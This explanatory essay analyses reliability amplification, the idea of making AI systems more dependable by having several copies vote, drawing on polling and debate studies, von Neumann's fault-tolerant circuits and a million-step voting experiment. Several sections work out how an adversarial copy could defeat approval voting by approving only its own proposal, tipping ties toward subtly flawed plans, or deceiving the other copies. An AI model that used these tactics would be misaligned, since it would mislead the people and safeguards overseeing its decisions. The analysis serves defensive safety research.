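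The models predicted how other models would vote much better than they judged whether their own answers were correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that confidence and predicted popularity mostly measure how the crowd will answer. In their view, the surprisingly popular rule fails because models rarely include an expert minority that knows the answer and expects the majority to miss it. This is especially plausible for samples from one model, because they all draw on the same stored knowledge. Among people, someone who answers that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania may know that Harrisburg is when the others don't.

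One experiment tested whether models agree even when there is nothing to know. The models had to choose A, B, C or D for each of 10,000 random strings of 32 characters. The experiment measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as their separate preferences for each letter would produce, and 1 if they always agree. The highest values were about 0.35. If both models used all four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they chose the same letter for about 51% of strings, compared with 25% by chance.

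Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this agreement to shared biases in the models' weights. Shared facts can't explain it, and kappa corrects for a shared preference for one letter. A simpler explanation may be that both models tend to repeat a letter they have just read. About three quarters of such strings contain a capital A, B, C or D by chance. The test shows that separate models can respond alike to meaningless input, but it doesn't measure how much this contributes to their shared mistakes on real questions.

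### How far the polling results reach

The exam results are the most striking, because the models did far worse than a coin toss. But there were only 35 questions, and the exam's makers had admitted questions of this type only if leading models answered them wrongly, which partly explains the low scores. The scores are still evidence of shared errors, since models with independent errors would not have repeated the mistakes of the models used to choose the questions. But the scores don't show how often such errors occur on ordinary questions.

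The preprint also contradicts itself about these questions. In the main text, choosing the opposite of the answer given by the surprisingly popular rule is right 80% of the time, so the rule itself does badly. According to the appendix, the exam has the expert minority that the rule needs, and the rule "yields large gains" on it. The results for individual models support the main text. Compared with a single sample, the rule changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +4.0 points, which is well within the margin of error for 35 questions.

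On Com2Sense, majority voting scored more than 20 points below a single sample for three of the four models tested. For GPT-oss-120B, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.2%. A drop that large is possible only if the model was right nearly half the time on many questions that the vote got wrong. With votes that close, a second set of samples would often produce a different majority. Yet changing the randomness setting altered the most common answer on only 1.5% of Com2Sense questions. The drop seems more likely to come from a fault in processing or scoring the answers than from voting itself.

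The questions about future events show that polling can't supply knowledge that the models lack. Single samples were right about half the time, so the models may have known nothing useful about these events, in which case no rule for combining their answers could have done better. On BoolQ, voting changed accuracy by −0.1 to +5.9 points, depending on the model. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about nine points, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

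Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes/no questions the most favourable setting for polling. Such questions make votes easy to count, but all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so the correct answer needs a majority to win. When Ai and colleagues kept the accuracies of their four simulated models fixed and increased the number of options from two to ten, majority voting improved from 85.1% to 95.5%. The five models Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested were also all open models that newer systems have overtaken, and the results may not carry over to those systems or to open-ended answers.

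The preprint's explanation of why voting works in mathematics is harder to accept. According to the preprint, voting works there because verifiers filter out wrong answers, and agreement is not a sign of truth. But self-consistency uses no verifier. It only counts answers, and researchers use the answer key only afterwards, to measure accuracy. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports a typical gain of 5–20% from self-consistency on tests that include StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, and ARC, a multiple-choice science test.

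The study's own mathematics data support the same conclusion. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems, and the most common answer was correct on all but 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. Liu's panel of four models could even replace a verifier. On GPQA, the candidate with the most support from the panel was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 26.3% when a single model judged the candidates.

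*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the polling study, claims more cautiously in its summary for general readers that polling usually doesn't make answers more truthful on questions whose answers are hard to check. It suggests treating agreement as a possible warning sign that a question needs evidence, tools or a human. Anyone following this advice would need another reason to suspect a question, because copies of a model also agree on questions they answer correctly, such as 17 times 24.

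## Deliberation and approval voting among three copies

In Christiano's own proposal for reliability amplification, the owner draws three copies at random and gives them time to discuss the question. Each copy then proposes an action and marks every proposal it finds acceptable, a method called *approval voting*. The owner carries out the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

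Approval voting suits the hospital's question because the copies don't have to agree on one plan. A copy that proposed moving routine surgery can also approve a plan to hire temporary nurses. If the third copy proposes the plan that leaves intensive care short of staff every weekend, the other two only have to notice the flaw and withhold their approval.

### The gain from three copies

The result depends on how many of the three copies are adversarial.

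| Adversarial copies | Probability | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | 97.03% |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | 2.94% |
| Two or three | 3ε² − 2ε³ | 0.03% |

If no copy is adversarial, all three proposals are good and any of them will do. Two adversarial copies can push a bad proposal through, and Christiano accepts that loss because it is so rare. That leaves the groups with one adversarial copy and two good ones. Let w be the probability that the bad proposal wins in such a group. If every group with two or more adversarial copies fails, then

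error = 3w·ε(1 − ε)² + 3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 3wε + 3ε²

The factor of 3 arises because a group of three copies is about three times as likely as a single copy to include an adversarial one. Voting improves reliability only if it more than offsets this increase.

| w | Error at ε = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97% |
| 1/3 | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.32% |
| 0.01 | 0.06% |
| 0 | 0.03% |

Choosing at random among the three proposals gives w = 1/3 and no gain. The table shows slightly more than 1% because the formula counts every group with two adversarial copies as a failure, although a random choice would sometimes pick the good proposal. At w = 0.1 the error is about 0.3ε, and at w = 0 the scheme does as well as a triple-run computer. If w is above zero, part of the error stays proportional to ε, so when ε is very small the scheme only divides the error rate by a fixed number instead of squaring it.

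### The adversarial copy also votes

A short calculation, which is not in Christiano's post, shows that approval voting needs more than a slight edge in recognising good proposals to reduce the error. Christiano hoped that even a slight edge would be enough.

Suppose good copies always approve good proposals, and each approves a bad one with probability b, independently of the other. The adversarial copy approves only its own proposal. Each good proposal then gets two approvals, from its author and from the other good copy. The bad proposal gets one from its author and up to two more. It wins outright if both good copies approve it, and there is a three-way tie if only one does, so

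w = b² + 2b(1 − b)/3 = b(2 + b)/3

w is below 1/3 only if b is below √2 − 1, or about 41%. If the good copies approve half of all bad proposals, w is 42% and the error rises to about 1.25%. If they approve everything, the bad proposal always wins by three approvals to two, and the error nearly triples.

Language models tend to approve everything. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a Llama 3 model played different experts, discussed a question and voted. Approval voting ended without a decision in 59% of cases, mostly because the copies approved so many answers that they tied. None of the copies was trying to win, but if one had approved only its own answer while the other two approved all three, its answer would have won.

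The problem was smaller in a study closer to the hospital's question. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, gave four agents different teaching roles, such as correcting misconceptions or keeping up motivation. The agents proposed replies to a simulated student, criticised and revised them, and then voted without seeing who had written each one. Several replies could be reasonable. Approval voting left 14% of votes unresolved, compared with 10% when each agent had a single vote and 3% when each divided 25 points among the replies.

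A different use of the same judgements would fulfil Christiano's hope. The owner picks one copy at random as the judge and considers only the other two proposals. If the judge is the adversarial copy, both of those proposals are good. If it is a good copy, it faces one good proposal and one bad one. Say it approves the good one with probability g and the bad one with probability b, and the owner tosses a coin if it approves both or neither. The bad proposal then wins with probability (1 − (g − b))/2. A good copy is the judge two thirds of the time, so

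w = (1 − (g − b))/3

Any edge now brings w below 1/3. With g = 1 and b = 1/2, w is 1/6 (about 17%), compared with 42% under approval voting.

### Nesting the scheme

The owner can treat a group of three as a single, more reliable copy and run the scheme again with three such groups. After L levels she has used 3ᴸ copies, and as long as the ε² terms stay small,

error ≈ (3w)ᴸ·ε

With w = 0.1, four levels (81 copies) reduce the error from 1% to about 0.009%. With w = 0, two levels (nine copies) reduce it to below one in three million. But with w = 0.3, which is only slightly better than a random choice, the error is still about 0.38% after ten levels (59,049 copies).

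These figures assume that w is the same at every level. It may be higher at later levels, because a bad proposal that reaches the second level has already got past two good copies. Suppose 30% of bad proposals look just as good as good ones, which gives them w = 1/3, and the other 70% never win. The average w at the first level is 0.1, and the error falls from 1% to about 0.3%. Nearly all the remaining bad proposals are convincing ones, so w is close to 1/3 at the next level and further levels do not reduce the error. Adversarial copies that could identify convincing flaws would make only proposals with those flaws, and then even the first level would not help.

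### Unequal abilities

Christiano's scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability, and he thought any such scheme would probably need this. He imagined a system that is usually a friendly human but has a small chance ε of being a malicious superintelligence. In a discussion between two humans and a superintelligence, the humans would probably follow its lead. That puts w close to 1 and the error close to 3ε, so the owner would be safer asking a single copy.

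An adversarial copy can also do damage after the others have rejected its proposal. If the two good copies approve each other's plans, each plan has two approvals, and the adversarial copy can decide between them by adding a third. Suppose each good copy's plan has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that only the adversarial copy can see. Choosing between the two plans at random would select a flawed one 1% of the time. The adversarial copy can raise this to about 2% by approving a flawed plan whenever there is one.

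The adversarial copy can do this in about 3% of groups, which raises the overall error by about 0.03 percentage points. This increase is small compared with the 1% of plans that were flawed anyway, but it is as large as all the error that remains at w = 0. If the adversarial copy is no cleverer than the other copies, they can prevent this by choosing the better plan themselves, but they have no defence against flaws too subtle for them to foresee.

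### The cost in thinking time

A triple-run computer does the same work three times, but Christiano's copies also have to argue and criticise one another's proposals within the same time limit, so each has less time to think about its own. He wasn't sure that anything could make up for this.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models, comparing three copies discussing a question over three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, so that both methods produced nine answers. Discussion took 1.6 times as long, and the models had to process 3.4 times as much text, because the copies had to reread one another's answers in every round.

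The growing transcripts also exceeded the amount of text that some models can take in at once. Before Ferreira and colleagues corrected this, discussion appeared 1.8 points less accurate than voting. Afterwards the two were about equally accurate. Averaged over four tests of arithmetic, word problems and general knowledge, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, discussion 84.4% and voting 84.8%.

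### Discussion compared with voting

Discussion improved on a single answer in that study, but so did a vote without discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had already separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They put questions from seven tests to five copies of a model, and compared a vote on the copies' initial answers with votes held after two, three or five rounds of discussion. They also varied which copies' answers each copy could see.

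| Model | Single copy | Vote without discussion | Best form of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Discussion lowered accuracy most in arithmetic. A single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time, and a vote among five was right 99% of the time. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the vote's accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. On some knowledge tests, discussion did slightly better than voting alone. For example, it scored 86% on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 83% for the vote.

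Choi and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a mathematical model that works as if each copy had an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. A copy answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then adds one ball for each answer it has seen from the group. If the others are on average as likely to be right as the copy is, the expected share of the correct colour stays the same. This makes the share a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

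In this model, discussion does not change how likely a copy is to be right on average, but it can remove the benefit of voting. If five copies are each right 81% of the time and discussion makes them always agree, their vote is right only 81% of the time. Qwen's arithmetic results were even lower, which suggests that some copies also gave up correct answers.

The theorem doesn't show that Christiano's scheme must fail, because it assumes that the copies can't recognise a good proposal, and he hoped they could. In the urn, a wrong answer adds as many balls as a right one. To see how much recognising good proposals could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from changing any correct answer. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%. Part of this gain must come from giving each copy several attempts, since a copy that reached a correct answer by luck then kept it.

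Real models have some of this ability. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, answers changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Groups of copies of one model overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities they started with, and groups of different models overturned 63.7%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. In a test with mixed groups, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed about the same.

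Longer discussion mainly makes copies agree. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared three copies that discussed a question with three that reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds. They used small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Answers after three rounds of discussion were 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the initial answers, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. But the discussing copies were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more likely than the solitary ones to all agree on a wrong answer.

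On questions where the copies had first disagreed, three copies that had held twelve rounds of discussion were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of voters. Three copies that had worked alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

This loss of independence would also weaken an approval vote. If discussion leads both good copies to the same verdict every time, the bad proposal wins whenever they approve it, and w rises from b(2 + b)/3 to b, or from 23% to 30% when b = 30%. The copies may also approve proposals without checking them much. Batra and colleagues interrupted copies that were about to change their answers after reading the others' messages. In about half to two thirds of cases, the copy favoured its new answer before writing any reasoning of its own.

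The order of the steps may matter. In Christiano's version, the copies talk before they make proposals. Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 58.3% to 65.7% when copies first answered independently and then saw one another's solutions but had no discussion. In a separate test, adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower accuracy slightly.

### Discussion of open questions

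Most of these tests use questions with one correct answer, and good copies agree on those without negotiating. The few results on open questions are hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues had five copies summarise news articles and discuss the summaries. They scored the best copy in each round by how many words its summaries shared with a reference summary. Three rounds of discussion barely changed that score, but this doesn't test whether the copies could have picked the best summary themselves. When Ferreira and colleagues asked for short biographies of computer scientists, discussion raised the share of checkable claims that were correct only from 54.6% to 55.6%.

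In the tutoring study by Qiu and Gill, the reply that was ahead before criticism and revision lost the final vote in 56% to 70% of turns, depending on the voting method. On science questions, simulated students improved most under approval voting, by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while students with a single tutor got slightly worse. These averages come from about 60 conversations per method. The comparison with a single tutor also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of having four proposals to choose from.

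### From mistaken copies to adversarial ones

Nearly all the models in these experiments made honest mistakes, but Christiano's scheme is meant to handle copies that deliberately promote bad proposals. Honest mistakes are easier to deal with in some ways. A mistaken copy may change its answer in response to a good argument, and it doesn't look for the most convincing error or withhold approval from good answers to help its own. However, mistaken copies often make the same mistake, so two of the three may well be wrong together, whereas Christiano's usual bad case has one adversarial copy and two good ones.

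A lone copy can sway the other two even without trying to deceive them. When the groups studied by Batra and colleagues started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the lone copy's answer in 17% to 27% of cases. The lone copy was sometimes right, so these figures do not measure w. The reasoning given for an answer also had more influence than the answer itself. For Qwen, a message with only the reasoning had about twice as much influence as one with only the final answer, which would favour a copy that argues well for a bad plan.

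Honest errors can spread in the same way. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had different models decide how bets on real events should be settled. After reading the others' reasoning, GPT-4o changed 26 correct answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to correct ones. DeepSeek made 3 changes for the worse and 9 for the better. The paper suggests that GPT-4o did worse because its errors were the least like the others', so when most of the other models made the same mistake, their reasoning could lead it to abandon a correct answer. Both differences could be due to chance, since there were so few changes.

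*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) compared the same discussion groups with and without a deceptive member. Each member saw only part of the evidence, so the group had to pool what it knew. Honest groups reached a correct majority in 261 of 360 runs. Adding a deceiver made the results worse for all three models tested, even though the comparison left out the deceiver's own vote. A group that combines honest evidence well may therefore still fail when one copy is adversarial.

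*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) reports results for panels of three different models that judged whether claims were true. A majority vote was right 73.4% of the time when all three were honest, 57.3% with one adversarial member and 36.9% with two. The adversarial members took the wrong side 87% to 100% of the time. Models that are normally right about 70% of the time could hardly do this unless they were told the answers, so abilities within these panels were probably unequal.

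Much of the drop comes from the honest members' own mistakes. When one member is always wrong on a yes/no question, the group gets the right answer only if both of the others are right. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time are both right only 49% of the time.

One adversarial member lowers the panel's accuracy by 16 points. Three members are three times as likely as one to include an adversary, so the panel's expected loss is about 48 points multiplied by ε. A single model that turned adversarial would fall from about 70% accuracy to between 0% and 13%, so its expected loss is 57 to 70 points multiplied by ε. By this rough estimate, the panel removes only about 15% to 30% of the harm, far less than the 70% that w = 0.1 would remove.

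Stan and Napoletano could do much better by using questions with known answers to learn which member to distrust. This works only if the same member is hostile every time. Christiano's owner draws new copies for each decision, so an adversarial copy has no track record by which to identify it.

They also found that honest members changed sides when adversarial ones challenged them, and that votes cast before the discussion were more reliable when there were adversarial members. For a yes/no claim, the owner can collect the votes first. That is harder with the hospital's plans, because a copy that notices intensive care will be short of staff every weekend can't tell the others before they vote.

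## Long chains of decisions

A hospital makes many decisions over a winter, and a system built from many copies may make thousands while answering one large question, so even a small error rate per decision adds up. The table extends the ten-decision example from *Iterated Amplification* to 1,000 decisions. The first three rows assume independent errors and one correct answer at each step. The last row assumes an error floor, so the error rate at each step stays at 0.1% no matter how many copies vote.

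| Method at each step | Error per step | Failure over 10 steps | Failure over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 9.6% | 99.996% |
| Vote among three | 0.03% | 0.3% | 26% |
| Vote among five | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any number of votes, with a floor | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

An error floor of 0.1% would hardly matter for a single decision, but a chain of 1,000 decisions would fail more often than not. To keep the chain's failure rate below 1%, the floor would have to be below about 0.001% per decision.

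These figures assume that one bad step ruins the whole chain. That is reasonable if a single adversarial action can do irreversible harm, but people often notice mistakes and correct them. If later steps repaired 90% of the bad ones, an error floor of 0.1% per step would have the same effect as one of 0.01%, and a chain of 1,000 steps would fail 9.5% of the time.

Current AI systems may not repair many of their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several language-model agents worked together. Most faults arose early, and in most runs the record already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the failure. The agents detected a fault in about a third of the runs but never removed its effects. The study can't show how often agents recover because it covered only failures, and it relied partly on AI tools to label them.

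### Computers built from unreliable parts

Early computer designers had the same problem with vacuum tubes. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed.

One of von Neumann's examples is a memory that stores a single yes or no by repeatedly feeding its output back into itself. Suppose it flips the value by mistake in 0.5% of cycles. The chance that it holds the right value is 68% after 100 cycles and almost exactly 50% after 1,000. By then the stored value is practically independent of the original, so he described the result as irrelevant rather than incorrect.

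His basic remedy was a part with three input lines that outputs whichever signal is more common. Suppose each line carries the wrong signal with probability η, and the voting part itself fails with probability ε. In general, the probability of a wrong output can be as high as ε + 3η. If the correct signals are yes, yes and no, for example, an error on either yes line is enough to change the output.

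Von Neumann obtained a much better bound under two conditions. The errors on the three lines must be independent, and all three lines must carry the same signal when everything works. The output is then wrong with probability at most

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With η = 1% and ε = 0.5%, this is 0.53%, compared with 3.5% in the general case. Without the condition that correct lines agree, the bound on the error grows at every step.

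The output can't be more reliable than the part that produces it. If each voting part fails with probability ε, the error under repeated voting settles at about ε + 3ε², as long as ε is below 1/6. Above 1/6, the signal decays until it is worthless. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whom von Neumann thanked for earlier discussions, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories trying to build a reliable computer from units that were right only slightly more than half the time. Von Neumann's 1/6 limit rules this out if the units that take the three-way votes are that unreliable too.

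Applying the method to a whole machine roughly tripled the number of parts for each step added to the longest chain of operations, so a chain of 160 steps would have needed about 10⁷⁶ times as many parts. Von Neumann therefore replaced each line with a bundle of lines carrying the same signal. The machine reads a bundle as yes if at least 93% of its lines are on and as no if at most 7% are. After every operation, an extra stage brings more of the bundle's lines into agreement with the majority.

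Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. If each part failed 0.5% of the time, the computer would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles of 17,500 lines would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He thought bundles this large were impractical with the technology of the day.

Péter Gács (1986) later stated the need for such repair more generally. Information stored anywhere during a computation can decay, so the machine has to maintain it actively. Von Neumann's design does this by using agreement, because a line that differs from most of its bundle is probably wrong. Disagreement is weaker evidence of error in a hospital plan, since a plan that differs from two others may still be good.

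A vote among AI copies has one advantage over von Neumann's circuits, because an ordinary program can count the votes and almost never makes a mistake. But if the copies have to judge one another's proposals, the voting step is unreliable, as it is in von Neumann's circuits.

### Copies with different plans

Christiano's three copies, described in the previous section, make a single decision. He thought a sequence of decisions would be harder, even if the copies made every choice well, because each copy may choose its first action as part of a longer plan that the others don't know.

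Suppose the hospital makes ten weekly decisions. One copy's plan is to move routine surgery to the spring so that operating-theatre nurses can retrain for intensive care. Its first step is to stop booking operations for January. The second copy's plan starts with calling an agency for temporary nurses, and the third copy's plan starts with ordering vaccines. All three plans are good, and the group chooses to stop the bookings.

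The next step is to enrol the theatre nurses on a course. The other two copies see only that the operating theatres will be empty in January, so they may suggest that the nurses take their holidays then. If the group votes again, two sensible copies may outvote the one that has information about what the empty theatres are for. If the group always follows the first copy instead, that copy's mistakes go uncorrected. With an independent 1% chance of a mistake in each of the nine remaining weeks, the plan fails 8.6% of the time.

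An adversarial copy could make a good first proposal and wait until the group depends on it before doing harm. If its first proposal looks as good as the others, the first vote makes the group no less likely to follow an adversarial copy than choosing a copy at random would.

Christiano's remedy is a *consensus private state*. A copy's private state is whatever it carries from one step to the next, such as its plan and the reasons behind it. The remedy requires that, for any private state one copy could develop alone, the copies can develop a joint version that serves the same purpose. If one copy then fails, the others can carry on. He thought it would also be enough for two copies to share such a state, as long as the third could settle a later dispute between them.

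In the hospital, the copies could write down when the nurses' retraining course starts and that the theatres will be empty so that the nurses can attend. In the second week, all three can then answer "What does the plan require now?", and correct copies will agree. A vote among three at each of the nine remaining steps cuts the failure rate from 8.6% to about 0.27%.

A shared plan also reduces how often the group faces an open question. Suppose the group can't get its error below 1% when it chooses a plan, as in the 99-to-1 example. If it chooses once and then votes on how to carry out the plan, it would fail about 1.3% of the time overall. If it had to make an equally open choice every week, it would fail 9.6% of the time. Real plans need revision, though, and each revision may be another open question.

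Christiano did not show that copies can always build such a state. Language models can easily pass notes to one another, but a plan may depend on details that its author left out. The shared plan can also spread one copy's error to all the others. If an adversarial copy hides a flaw in the plan, the others may unanimously carry out the flawed step.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to help a language model complete a very long calculation. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

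The MAKER system used a separate call to the model for each vote on a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next step.

At each step, MAKER sampled replies until one was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong replies are the same, and this becomes the earlier stopping rule for two options. If each reply is correct with probability p, the right one wins with probability

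pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the error rate that Meyerson and colleagues found for short replies. If each step required a lead of two votes, the chance of failure over the whole puzzle would be about 65%. A lead of three would reduce it to about 0.1%, and a lead of four would keep it at about 0.1% for a billion steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

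The cost is this low only because each vote is on a single move. If each call returned a series of moves, two replies would match only if every move matched. At an error rate of 1% per move, the paper's formula puts the cost at about 2.7 times as high for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 times as high for blocks of 1,000.

MAKER also discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Only about 90% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were correct, and bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning. Such replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two replies were both wrong. That number had been much higher than it would be if errors were independent.

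With GPT-4.1-mini and a required lead of three, the system completed the puzzle without error. Most steps needed only three valid replies, so the run took a little over three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues had first estimated the cost and error rate of several models. They found that more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if they had made no errors. The open model GPT-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but they chose GPT-4.1-mini because its online service was more dependable.

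Before the full run, they had tested for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. This was reassuring but not conclusive. If both runs failed together on 0.03% of steps, the test would still find no shared errors about 5% of the time, and the full puzzle would contain around 300 such steps. The full run is stronger evidence, although a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. One of them needed 18 rounds of voting.

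The puzzle meets von Neumann's condition because the strategy, the position and the previous move determine a single correct next move, and a program can compare the replies exactly. The puzzle also has a consensus private state, since the prompt contains everything a new copy needs to continue. The experiment shows that voting can make a model carry out a given plan very reliably, but the copies never had to choose the plan.

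Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separate *execution*, which means following a strategy, from *insight*, which means finding one. They expect that some uncertainty about insight steps may be impossible to remove. In a preliminary version for multiplying large numbers, some copies propose ways to split up the problem and others vote on a numbered list of proposals. This vote again depends on the copies recognising a good proposal.

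### Steps where votes fail or split

Later work has found limits to step-by-step voting even on tasks with clear answers. *LEAD* (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of checkers have to swap sides. On some hard steps the model consistently preferred the same wrong move, so extra votes didn't help, and one such step can ruin a run of any length. *LEAD* got further by having the model look several moves ahead on these steps, which can reveal that a move leads to a dead end.

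*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), another scheme for voting at each step, explicitly assumes that this does not happen. It requires errors to be independent, calls to be right more than half the time, and wrong answers not to converge. It also assumes that each action has one correct output, which is not true of most of the hospital's decisions.

Tasks on websites are closer to the hospital's problem, because a user can often reach the same page in several ways. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) sampled ten possible actions at each step of such tasks. On about 42% of steps, one action received more than 90% of the votes. On about 49%, the votes were widely spread, so there was no clear agreement to rely on. It's unclear from a split vote whether several actions were good or the model couldn't identify a good one.

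The paper proposes using a model as an arbiter when the votes are split and leaving near-unanimous votes alone. In one example, an agent was looking for meat substitutes in an online shop. Nine out of ten samples correctly chose to scroll down, but an arbiter overruled them and the task failed.

*DIANOIA* (2026) found little benefit from voting on the kinds of action that software agents often take. Voting over five samples raised accuracy by 2.0 points on short programming tasks and by 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions. The paper attributes the small gains to correct answers splitting the vote. Errors shared across samples could also explain part of the result.

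An owner could avoid matching individual actions by letting each copy finish the task and voting on the final answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that this raised accuracy by at most two points. The paper attributes this to early wrong actions that commit a run to the wrong path. Such actions can defeat a vote only if several runs reach the same wrong answer, so the errors must have been partly shared.

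Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer. For three of the four models, accuracy was 6 to 14 points higher on the tasks where three runs all agreed. But the runs all agreed on only 54% to 62% of the tasks, and the owner would need another method for the rest.

### Balancing capability and reliability

Christiano gave a condition under which alternating capability and reliability amplification improves a system in both respects:

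Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

One round of capability amplification increases capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′. One round of reliability amplification divides the error rate by R and reduces capability by Δ. Δ and Δ′ can be in any unit of capability, as long as both use the same one.

The logarithms appear because each round multiplies the error rate but adds to or subtracts from capability. To cancel the errors added by one round of capability amplification, the designer needs log R′ / log R rounds of reliability amplification, each of which lowers capability by Δ. The system makes progress if the total loss is less than Δ′, the capability gained. If log R′ / log R isn't a whole number, the designer can mix the two kinds of round in a suitable ratio.

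For example, suppose a round of capability amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes errors ten times as common, while a round of reliability amplification makes errors 100 times rarer and lowers capability by 2 units. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3/1 = 3 and the right side is 2/2 = 1, so the condition holds. Starting from an error rate of 0.01%, two rounds of capability amplification add 6 units and raise the error rate to 1%. One round of reliability amplification then returns the error rate to 0.01%, leaving a net gain of 4 units.

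A weaker method could fail. In the scheme with three copies, if a lone bad proposal wins 10% of the time, each round reduces errors by a factor R of only about 3.3. Cancelling a tenfold increase in errors then takes about 1.9 rounds. Each round uses 2 units of capability, so the total is 3.8 units, more than the 3 units gained.

If good copies always defeat a lone bad one, the error falls from ε to about 3ε², and R improves as the system becomes more reliable. With the same gains and costs in capability, one round of each adds 1 unit of capability. An error rate of 0.1% first rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the system becomes both more capable and more reliable. Starting from 1%, however, the error rises to about 10% and then falls only to 2.8%, so the system has to be fairly reliable at the start.

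Christiano also pointed out that some training methods may provide some of the needed reliability without a separate step. Suppose an overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and gives the wrong rating 1% of the time. These errors raise the average rating of a terrible action by at most 0.01, so a system trained to get high ratings should still avoid it. But training is imprecise, and a small remaining error rate could grow again in the next round of capability amplification.

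He thought the condition quite plausible but far from certain. He expected the reliability of the human overseer and of the training method to set lower limits on the error rate. At such a limit, another round of reliability amplification leaves the error unchanged, so R is 1 and log R is 0. The next round of capability amplification still multiplies the error by R′, and nothing can bring it below the limit.
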